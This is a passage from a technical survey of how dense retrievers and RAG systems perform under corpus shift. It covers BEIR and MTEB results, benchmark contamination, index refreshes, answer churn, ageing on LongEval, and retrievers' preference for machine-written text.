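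BEIR provides some evidence that learned word weights transfer badly. Thakur and colleagues tested DeepCT, which uses a language model trained on MS MARCO to estimate how important each word is within a document, then uses those weights in BM25 to rank documents. DeepCT scored 29.6 nDCG@10 on MS MARCO, compared with 22.8 for plain BM25, but on the other 18 datasets it scored 28% below BM25 on average. SPARTA, which also learns word weights, scored 20% below BM25 on those datasets.

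This comparison doesn't quite test the rarity problem, because DeepCT still takes rarity from the corpus and replaces only the word counts within each document. docT5query, also trained on MS MARCO, generates likely questions for each document and appends them to the text. BM25 then counts and weights the words as usual. docT5query beat BM25 alone on 11 of the 18 datasets. So a model trained on MS MARCO could add useful words to unfamiliar documents, but DeepCT was poor at estimating how much the words in them mattered.

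### Names the encoder has rarely met

According to Fayyaz and colleagues' review of earlier work, Sciavolino and colleagues found in 2021 that dense retrievers favour well-known people, places and things. This is probably because an encoder's training data contains many examples of a name like "Ireland" but few or none of a minor character's or an internal project's name. The encoder builds the vector for a new name from familiar word pieces, so it can end up near the vectors of names that only look similar. This would explain why DPR confused Thoros of Myr with an actor who had played Thor Heyerdahl. BM25 matches the words in a name directly, so it doesn't need earlier examples of that name.

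### Short documents, early sentences and exact words

A retriever can also score documents higher for features that have little to do with the question. To isolate these features, Fayyaz and colleagues used Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles in which annotators have marked facts such as the publisher of a video game. They used a template to turn each fact into a question, then built two versions of the article that differed in one respect and compared the retriever's scores for them. Each test used 250 questions.

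The results are paired t-statistics, each the average difference in score divided by its standard error. With 250 pairs, a t of 14.4 means the average difference is about 0.9 standard deviations of the individual differences.

- With the answer sentence first in the document, every retriever gave a higher score than when the same sentence came later.
- The answer sentence alone scored higher than the same sentence followed by the rest of the article.
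- If the question used the short form of a name, a document with that form scored higher than one with a longer form of the same name. For example, "Seyhun" matched "Seyhun" better than "Houshang Seyhoun". The t-statistic was 14.4 for Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO and 16.6 for Dragon+, the retriever with the second-best score in their test on Natural Questions.
- Extra mentions of the person or thing in the question raised the score, even in sentences that did not help to answer it.

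Some of these preferences are reasonable in moderation. A one-sentence passage that answers the question is arguably a better result than a long article containing the same sentence. The preferences become a problem when they outweigh the presence of an answer. In a further test, Fayyaz and colleagues gave each retriever two documents. One repeated the name twice and then made an irrelevant statement about it. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. Dragon+ preferred the document with the answer in 1.2% of the pairs and Contriever in 0.4%. The highest rates were 8.0% for ReasonIR-8B, a much larger retriever designed for questions that need reasoning, and 7.6% for ColBERTv2, which keeps a separate vector for each token.

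Fayyaz and colleagues attribute the preference for short text to the way an encoder compresses a document. Many encoders average the vectors of all the tokens. When the answer is one sentence of nine, it contributes only about a ninth of that average, and the rest comes from unrelated sentences. The other common method, taking the vector of one special token, also has difficulty fitting the whole document into a single vector. The preference for early sentences seems to come from training. Fayyaz and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Coelho and colleagues, which found that it appeared during contrastive pretraining and grew worse with fine-tuning on MS MARCO.

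These experiments used artificial documents made from Wikipedia text, and the last test deliberately combined every weakness. They show that the preferences exist, but not how often a real corpus triggers them. The corpus also stayed the same, so the experiments don't directly measure the effect of shift. But a uniform training corpus can hide these preferences, and shift can then expose them. DPR's passages were all 100 words long, so a preference for short passages could hardly alter its rankings. The same preference could alter rankings in a company's files, where lengths vary widely.

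TAS-B and ANCE are dense retrievers trained on MS MARCO with different losses. In BEIR's evaluation on TREC-COVID, the documents TAS-B retrieved had a median length of 10 words, compared with 160 for ANCE, and TAS-B scored 48.1 nDCG@10, compared with 65.4 for ANCE. Thakur and colleagues attribute the difference in length to the loss functions, so retrievers with the same training data can fail differently on the same new corpus.

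Larger models have not removed the dependence on exact words. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, altered queries for eight dense retrievers, six of them built on large language models. Replacing one word of an MS MARCO query with a synonym lowered nDCG@10 by 22–27%. A typing error did much less harm to the best of the large models (6–12%) than to Contriever (about 42%). The figures for synonyms probably overstate the problem, because an automatic tool chose the words and sometimes chose badly. One of their examples turns "when did the apple iphone se come out" into "when did the apple iphone se arriving out". (Retrievers can also prefer machine-written text, a problem that grows as a corpus fills with it.)

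### Queries that lie away from the documents

A retriever that scores passages well can still miss the right one, because most large systems don't score every passage. Comparing a query with 21 million vectors takes time, so these systems use approximate nearest neighbour search, which examines only a small part of the index. One common method groups the document vectors into clusters and searches the few clusters closest to the query. Another links each document to its neighbours in a graph and follows links towards the query.

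Both kinds of index are built around the positions of the documents, and they work best when queries fall among them. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Performance Degradation Caused by Out-of-Distribution Issues in Embedding-Based Retrieval*, found that queries often don't. They measured the gap as the squared distance between the average query vector and the average document vector:

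$$\text{MMD}^2=\left\|\,\mathbb{E}[q]-\mathbb{E}[y]\,\right\|^2$$

For two retrievers on MS MARCO, the vectors of real queries lay well outside the region occupied by document vectors. To reach the same recall, the search had to examine many more candidates for a real query than for a query vector drawn from the documents.

Contrastive training widened the gap between query and document vectors. As Bao and colleagues fine-tuned the two retrievers, the distance between queries and their own positive passages steadily increased, even though the loss is meant to bring them together. The loss doesn't prevent this, because adding the same vector c to every document vector changes each document's score for query q by the same amount, q·c, which leaves the loss unchanged.

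One experiment tested whether the gap was to blame by adding a penalty on the distance between queries and documents during training. The query and document embeddings moved closer together, and at equal recall the search ran up to 2.6 times faster for one retriever and up to 4.1 times faster for the other. Recall at a given speed also rose, mostly at fast settings that examined few candidates.

Bao and colleagues use "out of distribution" differently from the rest of the field, to mean a mismatch between queries and documents that exists from the first day of use. A change of corpus or users might widen the mismatch, but their tests on MS MARCO and Natural Questions did not cover that. An operator can check whether the mismatch matters by running a sample of queries with exact search, which compares each query with every document. If recall improves a lot, the index is at fault and retraining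 the encoders may be unnecessary.

A related idea is that document vectors crowd into a narrow region, where a small change in the query can change their ranking. Li and colleagues found that retrievers with more crowded vectors lost more accuracy from misspellings and synonyms. On MS MARCO the correlations were 0.91 and 0.97, though across only seven retrievers. When they trained a small model with a penalty on crowding, the average cosine similarity between documents on one dataset fell from 0.80 to 0.14, but the model did not become consistently more robust. Crowding therefore seems to be a symptom of poor robustness rather than its cause, at least in a model of that size.

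### Five years of tests on new corpora

BEIR made the problem widely known in 2021. Thakur and colleagues tested ten systems on 18 datasets other than MS MARCO, and most of the neural systems had been trained only on MS MARCO. On MS MARCO, TAS-B scored 40.8 nDCG@10 and BM25 scored 22.8. On the other 18 datasets, BM25 was hard to beat. On average, TAS-B scored 2.8% below BM25, ANCE scored 7.4% below, and DPR, which was trained on four sets of trivia and search questions, scored 47.7% below.

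Two other systems trained on MS MARCO did better. ColBERT, which keeps a vector for every token instead of one per document, scored 2.5% above BM25. A cross-encoder, which processes the question and a document together and so doesn't have to compress the document in advance, scored 11% above BM25 and beat it on 16 of the 18 datasets. The cross-encoder only re-ordered BM25's top 100 results, but ColBERT searched without using BM25. Since both designs did well with the same training data, narrow training data can't fully explain the dense retrievers' failures. Fitting each document into one vector is probably part of the cause.

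BEIR's scores were also somewhat unfair to dense retrievers. Nobody can judge every document for every question, so annotators usually judge what some existing systems return, and the benchmark counts everything else as irrelevant. Many of those systems matched words. On TREC-COVID, annotators had never seen 31.8% of TAS-B's top ten results, compared with 6.4% of BM25's. When Thakur and colleagues judged the 980 missing question–document pairs, ANCE's score rose from 65.4 to 73.5 and BM25's from 65.6 to 66.8, which put ANCE clearly ahead.

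Newer retrievers could still lose to BM25 on an unfamiliar corpus in 2025. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, compared BM25 with BGE, a popular dense retriever, using recall at 5:

| Questions | BGE | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 64.6 | 35.9 |
| BioASQ (biomedical abstracts) | 36.1 | 45.2 |
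| BioASQ, padded with redundant wording | 33.0 | 25.0 |

The drop in BGE's score means little, because the BioASQ corpus is more than five times as large. Corpus size is a weaker explanation for the change in which retriever scored higher, since both retrievers searched the same corpus each time. That change fits the word-rarity explanation, because biomedical questions contain technical terms that BM25 can match exactly.

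This result is limited evidence for BM25's advantage. BioASQ's organisers found the documents for annotation by matching words, so its labels favour BM25, as TREC-COVID's did, though nobody has measured by how much. A second version of BM25, which treated titles as a separate field, scored only 39.3. The advantage also depends on how people write their questions, because BM25 gives weight to every rare word, including those that don't matter. When Perçin and colleagues had a language model pad the questions with related but useless information, BM25 lost 20 points and BGE only three, which put BGE back in the lead.

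Li and colleagues' study covers 30 datasets and nine retrievers, including three general-purpose ones built on large language models: Qwen3, Linq and GTE. These take a short instruction describing the task along with each query. Three others, ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed, have extra training for questions that require reasoning. Besides MS MARCO and 13 datasets from BEIR, the study uses two newer benchmarks. BRIGHT has 12 datasets in which the right document may share neither words nor an obvious topic with the question, such as a theorem that solves a maths problem. BrowseComp-Plus has hard research questions over web pages that average 5,000 words. The average nDCG@10 scores are:

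| Retriever | Type | BEIR | BRIGHT | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Word matching | 42.0 | 14.5 | 4.1 |
| Contriever | Small encoder | 47.3 | 15.0 | 6.7 |
| BGE-M3 | Small encoder | 50.3 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 | Instruction-tuned | 64.9 | 22.7 | 19.4 |
| Linq | Instruction-tuned | 62.2 | 24.2 | 11.6 |
| GTE | Instruction-tuned | 62.8 | 23.3 | 17.6 |
| ReasonIR | Reasoning | 52.7 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
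| DIVER | Reasoning | 53.5 | 29.0 | 17.5 |
| ReasonEmbed | Reasoning | 48.3 | 37.9 | 16.5 |

The instruction-tuned retrievers score far above BM25 on every benchmark. The retrievers trained for reasoning do well on the kind of task they were tuned for and worse elsewhere, which Li and colleagues call a "specialization tax". ReasonEmbed, which is built on a Qwen3 model, scores 15 points above the Qwen3 retriever on BRIGHT and 17 points below it on BEIR. ReasonIR seems to gain almost nothing from specializing, since Linq matches it on BRIGHT and beats it by nearly ten points on BEIR. These retrievers also differ in size, base model and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning data.

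### Adjusting for the difficulty of datasets

Li and colleagues did not want to rely on raw averages, because datasets differ in difficulty and in their number of queries. They fitted a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that separates systematic effects from random variation between groups. For retriever i on query l of dataset k, the score is

$$y_{ikl}=\beta_0+\beta_i^{M}+\beta_j^{F}+\beta_{ij}^{M\times F}+u_k+v_{kl}+\epsilon_{ikl}$$

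β₀ is an overall baseline, β^M is the effect of the retriever, and β^F is the effect of a category j, such as corpora taken from online forums. β^{M×F} is the extra effect of combining that retriever with that category. The random terms u_k and v_{kl} represent the difficulty of the dataset and of the query, and ε is the remaining variation. Setting the random terms to zero, their average, gives an adjusted score, which is the expected result on a dataset of average difficulty.

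By this measure, the instruction-tuned retrievers again score highest, averaging 46 to 48 across five types of corpus, compared with 27 for BM25. The type of corpus had no clear effect by itself (p = 0.054), but its interaction with the retriever was very large, meaning that some types were much harder for particular retrievers but none was reliably harder for all of them.

The adjusted scores for particular categories need more caution. ReasonEmbed's adjusted score on corpora from online communities is only 4.5, although its lowest raw score on the category's nine datasets is 35.5 and it is the best retriever in the study on seven of them. The low adjusted score appears to come from Quora, a dataset for finding duplicate questions, which supplies 10,000 of the category's 11,397 queries. ReasonEmbed scored 48.5 on Quora, while most of the others scored above 80. The statistical model behind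 the adjusted scores has no term for how one retriever does on one dataset, so it treats the Quora result as typical of the whole category. For the other eight retrievers, the adjusted score is their Quora score minus 49 to 51 points. Li and colleagues also report a "near-complete failure" of ReasonEmbed on how-to and advice questions, with adjusted scores below 1, which probably has the same cause. The specialization tax is visible in the raw scores and doesn't depend on these estimates, but it would be a mistake to reject ReasonEmbed for a forum search because of the 4.5.

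### Has broad training data solved the problem?

There is a good case that this problem has become less common. The retrievers that failed in 2021 had learned from one or a few sets of questions. Current ones train on many collections from many fields, so fewer corpora are new to them. Thakur and colleagues' 2021 study and Li and colleagues' study share 13 BEIR datasets. TAS-B beat BM25 on six of them in the first study, and Qwen3 beat it on 12 in the second. Across all 30 datasets that Li and colleagues tested, BM25 beat Qwen3 on only two and tied on one. Their version of BM25 is sometimes weak. On the fact-checking set FEVER it scores 60.3, where Thakur and colleagues' version scored 75.3, but Qwen3 scores 91.8, so a better baseline would not change the result.

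But a good average supports the case only if the next corpus behaves like the average one and the test corpora really were unfamiliar to the retriever.

The exceptions show why the first assumption is risky. One is Touché-2020, an argument-retrieval dataset on which BM25 scores 44.4 and Qwen3 scores 35.7. The other is a BRIGHT dataset about Pony, a little-used programming language. Qwen3 scores 1.0 on it, GTE 2.5 and BM25 7.9, while Linq, a similar kind of model, scores 23.7. The overall averages don't reveal these results. The study also omits five BEIR datasets, including BioASQ, so it can't show whether a current retriever would reverse Perçin and colleagues' result.

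*Adaptive Structured Transformation* reports that fine-tuning a retriever on data that seems relevant but doesn't match the target can make it perform worse than it did before fine-tuning.

The second assumption is in more doubt, because BEIR is no longer reliably zero-shot. Roig (2025), citing other work in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, states that researchers now routinely train on BEIR datasets. The same problem affects the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), the main public leaderboard for embedding models, which includes retrieval alongside tasks such as classification and clustering. In *Maintaining MTEB* (2025), its maintainers Chung, Kerboua and colleagues write that the highest-ranking models on the older English version got their scores by training on benchmark tasks.

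Developers train a retriever on a dataset's official training split and then report results on its test split. The retriever usually hasn't memorised the test answers, but both splits share the same corpus, style of question and standard of relevance, so its test score is little evidence of how well it will work on an unfamiliar corpus.

Chung and colleagues responded with a zero-shot score for each model:

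$$z=1-\frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

Here n_total is the number of datasets in the benchmark and n_train is the number the model trained on. A model trained on one of twenty datasets scores 95%. At first the leaderboard showed only models that scored 100% or had unknown training data. Users objected that this punished honesty, since disclosing one overlapping dataset removed a model from the leaderboard, while models with undisclosed training data stayed. The maintainers dropped the filter and now display the information instead.

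The zero-shot score is a coarse measure, as Chung and colleagues acknowledge. It depends on what developers disclose, treats all datasets alike, and misses training data that merely resembles a test set, such as synthetic questions written in the same style. A retriever with a high score can still perform well, as e5-mistral-7b-instruct does across the newer English version, where its score is 95%.

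Li and colleagues' results suggest that the recent progress is mostly real and not due to contamination. Of their 13 BEIR datasets, six have public training splits and seven do not. Qwen3 leads BM25 by an average of 24 points on the six and 22 points on the seven. If training on BEIR's own splits explained most of the lead, its lead on the seven should be much smaller. The comparison isn't conclusive, because some of the seven closely resemble common training sets. For example, Climate-FEVER uses practically the same Wikipedia corpus as FEVER.

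Qwen3 scores about 1.5 to 1.6 times as high as BM25 on both benchmarks. Its lead on BRIGHT is only eight points because retrievers generally score lower there, so the smaller lead isn't counterevidence.

A cleaner test would use documents that no developer has seen. RTEB, the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark, is an attempt at this and is now central to the retrieval section of the MTEB leaderboard. According to *HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026), RTEB covers fields such as law, finance, code and medicine in several languages, and combines public datasets with private ones to guard against contamination and overfitting.

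A model may score lower on private datasets than on public ones just because the private datasets are more difficult. BM25 can serve as a control, since it has no training data to contaminate. Suppose a dense retriever scores 70 on the public sets and 58 on the private ones, while BM25 scores 45 and 41. BM25's four-point drop is a rough estimate of the difference in difficulty, which leaves eight points of the dense retriever's drop to explain. The retriever may have been trained on the public datasets or close relatives of them, or its developer may have chosen between versions by their public scores. The private datasets may also be full of specialist terms that dense retrievers handle badly, which would be ordinary distribution shift without contamination.

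For someone choosing a retriever, the size of the gap matters more than its cause, and the score on private datasets is the better guide to performance on unfamiliar documents. But outsiders can't check private datasets for the kind of labelling bias that Thakur and colleagues found in TREC-COVID, and a private collection of legal or medical text may still be a poor match for a particular company's files.

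## When the corpus changes and the model does not

Operators deal with changes to their existing corpus more often than they move to an unfamiliar one. The corpus gains and loses documents and ages, while the retriever and reader keep the same weights. These changes are smaller than a move to a new corpus, and retrieval was meant to make them easy to handle.

### Replacing the index

Lewis and colleagues tested this in their original RAG paper. They listed 82 world leaders' positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and built one index from each month's copy of Wikipedia. They then asked the same model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index. The table gives the share of correct answers:

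| Index | Asked about 2016 leaders | Asked about 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned their model with a 2018 Wikipedia index, then swapped in a 2016 index without retraining and asked who held 82 leadership positions that had changed hands between those dates. The model's answers followed the index. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index, so the older index worked about as well as the one used in fine-tuning. The two-point gap is too small to be meaningful with 82 questions. When the years didn't match, accuracy fell to 12% for 2016 leaders with the 2018 index and 4% for 2018 leaders with the 2016 index. The first figure is probably higher because a 2018 article often still names the previous leader, while a 2016 article rarely names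 the next one.

This swap was only a mild shift for the model. Both editions come from the same encyclopedia and share a style, the same frozen encoder produced the vectors for both indexes, and the short questions resemble those in Natural Questions.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can switch to documents of another kind. It also covers only questions whose answers should have changed, so it doesn't test whether the new index changed answers that should have stayed the same.

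### Plugging in another domain

In *RETRO-LI*, Rashiti, Karunaratne and colleagues (2024) used Wikipedia articles to train a small model built on GPT-2. The model takes in encoded versions of retrieved passages through extra attention layers, rather than as text in its prompt. After training, they replaced its database with text from another source, such as Reuters news or the miscellaneous web pages of SlimPajama, without changing any weights.

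They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The middle column below shows what the retrieval-trained model does when it gets no retrieved text:

| Text | Model without retrieval | Retrieval model, no documents | Retrieval model, new documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.6 | 19.7 | 19.6 |
| Reuters | 168.9 | 155.1 | 153.2 |
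| CNN/DailyMail | 171.6 | 168.8 | 166.3 |
| SlimPajama | 489.5 | 481.1 | 472.9 |

The new documents helped, but not much. On Reuters, nearly 14 of the 16 points of improvement remained when the model got no documents. On SlimPajama, the documents accounted for about half of the gain. When Rashiti and colleagues added heavy random noise to the encoded passages, perplexity rose by less than 1%, which they take as a sign of robustness. But the same noise removed almost half of what the Reuters documents had contributed, so the small rise partly reflects how little the model was using the documents.

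Changing the weights lowered perplexity far more. After three training passes over 439,000 tokens of Reuters text, the retrieval model's perplexity fell from 176.4 to 31.9. (The starting figure differs from the table because this test scored a different number of tokens per sequence.) The perplexity of the model without retrieval fell from 184.6 to 29.6, slightly lower than the retrieval model's.

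Perplexity depends on style and format as well as facts, and fine-tuning probably taught the model mostly style. A model could predict Reuters prose badly and still take the right name from a Reuters article. So the results don't contradict those of Lewis and colleagues, but they suggest that a new database is much better at supplying facts than at adapting a model to a new kind of text.

### Answers that change while accuracy does not

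Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, looked for side effects that the leaders experiment could not reveal. They used an index of FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages, divided into seven parts called shards, and could search the first shard, the first three or all seven. The main test compared searching one shard with searching all seven on 400 Natural Questions items, with the same model, prompt and search method. For each question, the system retrieved eight documents and gave up to 1,200 characters of each to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model that could also draw on its own knowledge or answer "UNKNOWN".

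A language model can answer the same prompt differently on two tries, so a different answer after an update may have nothing to do with the update. Ning and Li therefore collected two answers per question with each index. Let L_a and L_b be the answers with one shard, H_a and H_b the answers with seven, and k(x, y) equal 1 if two answers agree and 0 otherwise. For question i,

$$w_i=\frac{k(L_a,L_b)+k(H_a,H_b)}{2},\qquad c_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{r,s\in\{a,b\}}k(L_r,H_s)$$

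Here w_i is the agreement between repeated answers with the same index, and c_i is the agreement between answers with different indexes. Excess answer churn is the average difference over all N questions:

$$\hat{D}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_i-c_i)$$

Suppose the model gives one answer twice with the small index and another answer twice with the large one. Then w_i is 1, c_i is 0, and the question adds the maximum of 1 to the sum. If the model picks between two answers at random with either index, w_i and c_i both average 0.5, so the question adds 0 on average.

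Two answers counted as agreeing if a DeepSeek model judged that they stated the same fact. The model didn't see the reference answer or which index had produced each answer. Answers from different indexes disagreed 21.125% of the time, and repeated answers from the same index disagreed 10.875% of the time. Excess churn, the difference between these rates, was 10.25 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 7.2 to 13.4. An engineer who asked each question once before the update and once after it, and attributed every disagreement to the update, would overestimate its effect by about a factor of two.

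Meanwhile, exact match fell by only 1.50 points. Pairing each answer from the small index with one from the large index gives 800 comparisons. In 46 of them the answer stopped matching the reference, and in 34 it started to match, so the net loss was 12 in 800. In another 155, the answer changed to a different fact but neither version matched the reference, which exact match can't register at all. (These counts include the model's ordinary variation.)

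Nearly all of the excess churn came from a minority of questions. On 40 of the 400, the model gave the same fact twice with one shard and a different fact twice with seven. Ning and Li give these examples:

| Question | One shard | Seven shards | Matches the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darth Vader's Star Destroyer | Devastator | Executor | Only before |
| Who plays Jill Bigelow in *Line of Duty*? | UNKNOWN | Polly Walker | Only after |
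| When did Rachel have her baby? | April 4, 2002 | May 16, 2002 | Neither |
| Top three in the Grand National | The 2013 horses | The 2019 horses | Neither |

For 35 of the 40 questions, none of the four answers matched the reference, so exact match didn't detect the change. A more lenient measure of accuracy might have detected some of these flips. Others come from ambiguous questions. The Grand National question, for example, doesn't give a year, so both answers may be right for different years.

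The retrieved documents changed much more than the answers did. On average, only 1.19 of the eight documents were the same with both indexes, and no question kept all eight. Answers from different indexes still agreed 78.9% of the time. The indexes had slightly fewer documents in common for questions with stable flips than for the rest, but the difference was too uncertain to explain the flips.

Two further tests showed the same pattern. On 200 TriviaQA questions, excess churn was 2.1 points while exact match rose by 1.25. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 100 of the original questions, excess churn was 8.75 points while exact match rose by 3. The judge seems reliable enough, since an OpenAI model agreed with it on 95.7% of the pairs in a sample of 50 questions.

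The 10% rate may not be typical. Ning and Li tested one index, one order of adding shards and models from one company. Retrieval also wasn't helping in their system, where the model's exact match on the main test was 17.6% with no documents and 15.1% with seven shards. A system with better retrieval might give steadier answers because the right document would keep ranking first, or it might depend more on its documents and change its answers more often. Growth in a fixed web collection also differs from a refresh that replaces old facts with new ones.

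Their audit is still easy to copy. An operator chooses questions before seeing any results, changes only the index, and collects at least two answers per question from each system, old and new. For 400 questions, this takes at least 1,600 answers. A judge then compares the answers without knowing which system wrote them, and a person reviews the stable flips that matter most. Ning and Li set no limit for acceptable churn, because a change may be a correction, as it was for Jill Bigelow. Operators who release an update to correct outdated facts should expect some churn, and it is useful to check whether it occurs on questions about those facts.

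### Ageing

A search system can also get worse slowly, as its documents and its users' interests move away from the data used to build it. LongEval, a yearly evaluation of search systems, measures this by testing each system on later snapshots of a collection. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 2025, when teams built systems with data from the French search engine Qwant up to February 2023, then ran them unchanged on data from March to August. Users' clicks supplied the relevance judgements.

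The table gives nDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100:

| System | March | May | August | Change, March to August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, the best system in August | 48.7 | 48.4 | 38.1 | −22% |
| Baseline that promotes documents with past clicks | 52.9 | 49.8 | 37.4 | −29% |
| RACOON, the best system in March | 54.6 | 45.2 | 36.8 | −33% |
| BM25 | 28.2 | 29.3 | 25.4 | −10% |

BM25, which has no learned weights, again serves as a control, and its 10% drop is a rough estimate of how much harder the August snapshot was. The other three lost more. RACOON and the click baseline reuse relevance data from earlier months, which helps only while the same queries and documents keep appearing. The click baseline led BM25 by 24.7 points in March and by 12.0 in August. RISE expands queries with a language model and uses page titles and web addresses, and its lead over BM25 shrank from 20.5 points to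 12.7.

Most of the loss came between May and August. From March to May, BM25 improved and RISE barely changed, so the decline doesn't look steady, and something about the August snapshot was probably different. The ranking of the systems hardly changed between March and August (rank correlation 0.89), so a system chosen in March would still have been a sensible choice in August.

Results for scientific papers show that a raw trend can mislead. Cancellieri and colleagues' second task used papers from the CORE collection, with one snapshot from late 2024 and one from January 2025. Most scores rose sharply between the two, and one version of BM25 went from 10.2 to 29.2. The system can't have improved just because time passed, so the queries or the click data must have changed.

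In the 2026 edition, scores fell instead. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci*, combined BM25 over the full text of papers with information about when each paper appeared. Their best runs scored 28.5, 26.7 and 18.0 over three snapshots, a drop of 37%, while the reference BM25 system lost 48%. Yang and Wu warn against reading this as a reason to promote recent papers in general. The size of BM25's drop is also a reason for caution about LongEval itself, because BM25 has no learned weights that could have aged.

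LongEval tests whole search systems but evaluates only their rankings, so it doesn't measure how changes in the corpus affect answers. That effect depends on whether a fact is stable, new or changed. Changed facts can cause knowledge conflicts, and older pages still in the corpus may support the outdated answer. Accuracy on a test that mixes the three kinds of fact can be high mainly because most facts are stable. Lewis and colleagues avoided this problem by asking only about changed facts, but they replaced the whole encyclopedia with a newer version at once, whereas most real corpora keep some of their old pages.

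### Machine-written text

The web is also filling with text written by language models, which can change a retriever's results even if the facts in the corpus stay the same. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, named the problem source bias. They had Llama 2 rewrite every document in SciFact and in a version of Natural Questions, then put the originals and the rewrites into one corpus. Human annotators checked 50 examples from each dataset and judged the two versions equally relevant to the question in at least 98% of cases.

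A fair retriever should rank each version first about equally often. Dai and colleagues calculated nDCG twice from the same ranking, counting only human-written documents as correct and then only machine-written ones. Their measure of bias is

$$\text{Relative }\Delta=\frac{\text{nDCG}_{\text{human}}-\text{nDCG}_{\text{LLM}}}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\text{nDCG}_{\text{human}}+\text{nDCG}_{\text{LLM}}\right)}\times 100\%$$

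On SciFact, counting only the top result, ANCE scored 15.3 for human text and 24.7 for machine text. The difference of −9.4, divided by the average of 20.0, gives a relative difference of −47%. Every dense retriever tested had a negative relative difference. BM25's was +23.9%, but its preference disappeared when ChatGPT wrote the rewrites. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) likewise describes the preferences of word-matching methods as varying. Re-ranking made the bias worse, and MonoT5 reached −67.3% when re-ordering BM25's results.

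These figures overstate the effect for most RAG systems. ANCE's score goes from −47% to −14% when the top five results count, because the human-written version often appears just below its rewrite. A reader that receives several passages may well get both.

#### Where the preference comes from

Dai and colleagues suspected that retrievers favour predictable text. Language models tend to write text with low perplexity, and dense retrievers are themselves built from language models. *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea into a causal account.

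Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, challenge the explanation that retrievers favour machine text because it is more predictable. They point out that the retrievers in the original study had all been fine-tuned on MS MARCO. Before that fine-tuning, Contriever favoured human text on SciFact by 19.9%, and afterwards it favoured machine text by 25.5%. When they fine-tuned the earlier version on human-written passages from Natural Questions, its preference for human text on that dataset reached 96.4%. When they used Llama 2's rewrites of the same passages instead, it favoured machine text by 49.7%. If predictability were the cause, a retriever should usually give the higher score to the version that is more predictable to its own encoder. Contriever did so for only 42.2% of the SciFact pairs, which is below chance.

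In Xion and Nejdl's results, fine-tuning on MS MARCO moved retrievers towards machine text in five of eight combinations of retriever and dataset and towards human text in the other three, so the effect is less consistent than they write. Seven of the eight still ended up favouring machine text. Some of the retrievers barely worked after fine-tuning. One retriever's score on human-written SciFact documents fell from 21.7 to 3.0, so its preferences are weak evidence of how a usable retriever would behave.

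A larger study by Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, supports the main point. They tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets, measuring the share of human text in the top five results minus the share of machine text, with higher ranks counting for more. The five retrievers trained mainly on labelled relevance data favoured machine text on every dataset, though not always significantly. Results for general-purpose embedding models were mixed, and one, BCE, strongly favoured human text on several datasets.

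Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned three retrievers on MS MARCO. In 34 of 42 cases the preference moved towards machine text, and Contriever's score on MS MARCO fell from +0.280 to +0.012. In most of the other cases, a strong initial preference for machine text weakened. Together with Xion and Nejdl's results, this suggests that training on MS MARCO gives a retriever a moderate preference for machine text, whatever its preference was before.

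Their explanation is that the passages annotators marked as relevant differ in style from the rest of the corpus. In MS MARCO, these passages are more predictable and use slightly rarer words, and machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to recognise the style of relevant passages will therefore score the rewrites higher. These two features explain very little, since the correlation between perplexity and retrieval score is only about −0.03. But the average difference between the vectors of relevant and irrelevant passages points in a similar direction to the average difference between the vectors of machine and human text, so the retriever may be using other features that relevant passages and machine text share. Length is not the main cause, because the preference remained when Huang and colleagues made the machine versions longer than the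 originals.

If the preference is learned from data, it can be reduced. Huang and colleagues weakened it by choosing training negatives that resemble the positives in style, and also by removing the shared direction from the vectors of a trained retriever.

#### How much it matters in use

All these experiments use artificial corpora in which every human document has a machine-written twin with the same meaning. On the real web, a machine-written page may add errors, repeat a source that is already in the index or cover something nobody else has written about. The experiments show which version a retriever picks when the content is equal, but not how often machine text displaces a better page or makes an answer wrong. Someone can also plant documents to steer a system's answers, which is a security problem as well as a change in the corpus.

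The reader may not share the retriever's preference. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* describes tests in which three language models were told who had written each source and had to cite sources for their answers. The labels changed citation quality by 3 to 18%, and the models could favour sources labelled as human-written. Most retrieved pages carry no such label, so this preference would rarely offset the retriever's.

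## How a reader becomes fitted to the documents it was trained on

A reader's behavior, like a retriever's, comes largely from its training data. Training adjusts the reader to make the correct answer more likely, given the question and the retrieved passages. The reader can find the answer in the passages or produce it from its parameters, and training strengthens whichever method works on the training examples. How much the reader relies on retrieved passages therefore depends on how useful they were in training.

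Retrieved passages may bury the evidence in irrelevant text or not contain it at all. Papers often call both problems "low retrieval quality", but training on one affects a reader's behavior differently from training on the other.

### Controlled mixtures of relevant and irrelevant passages

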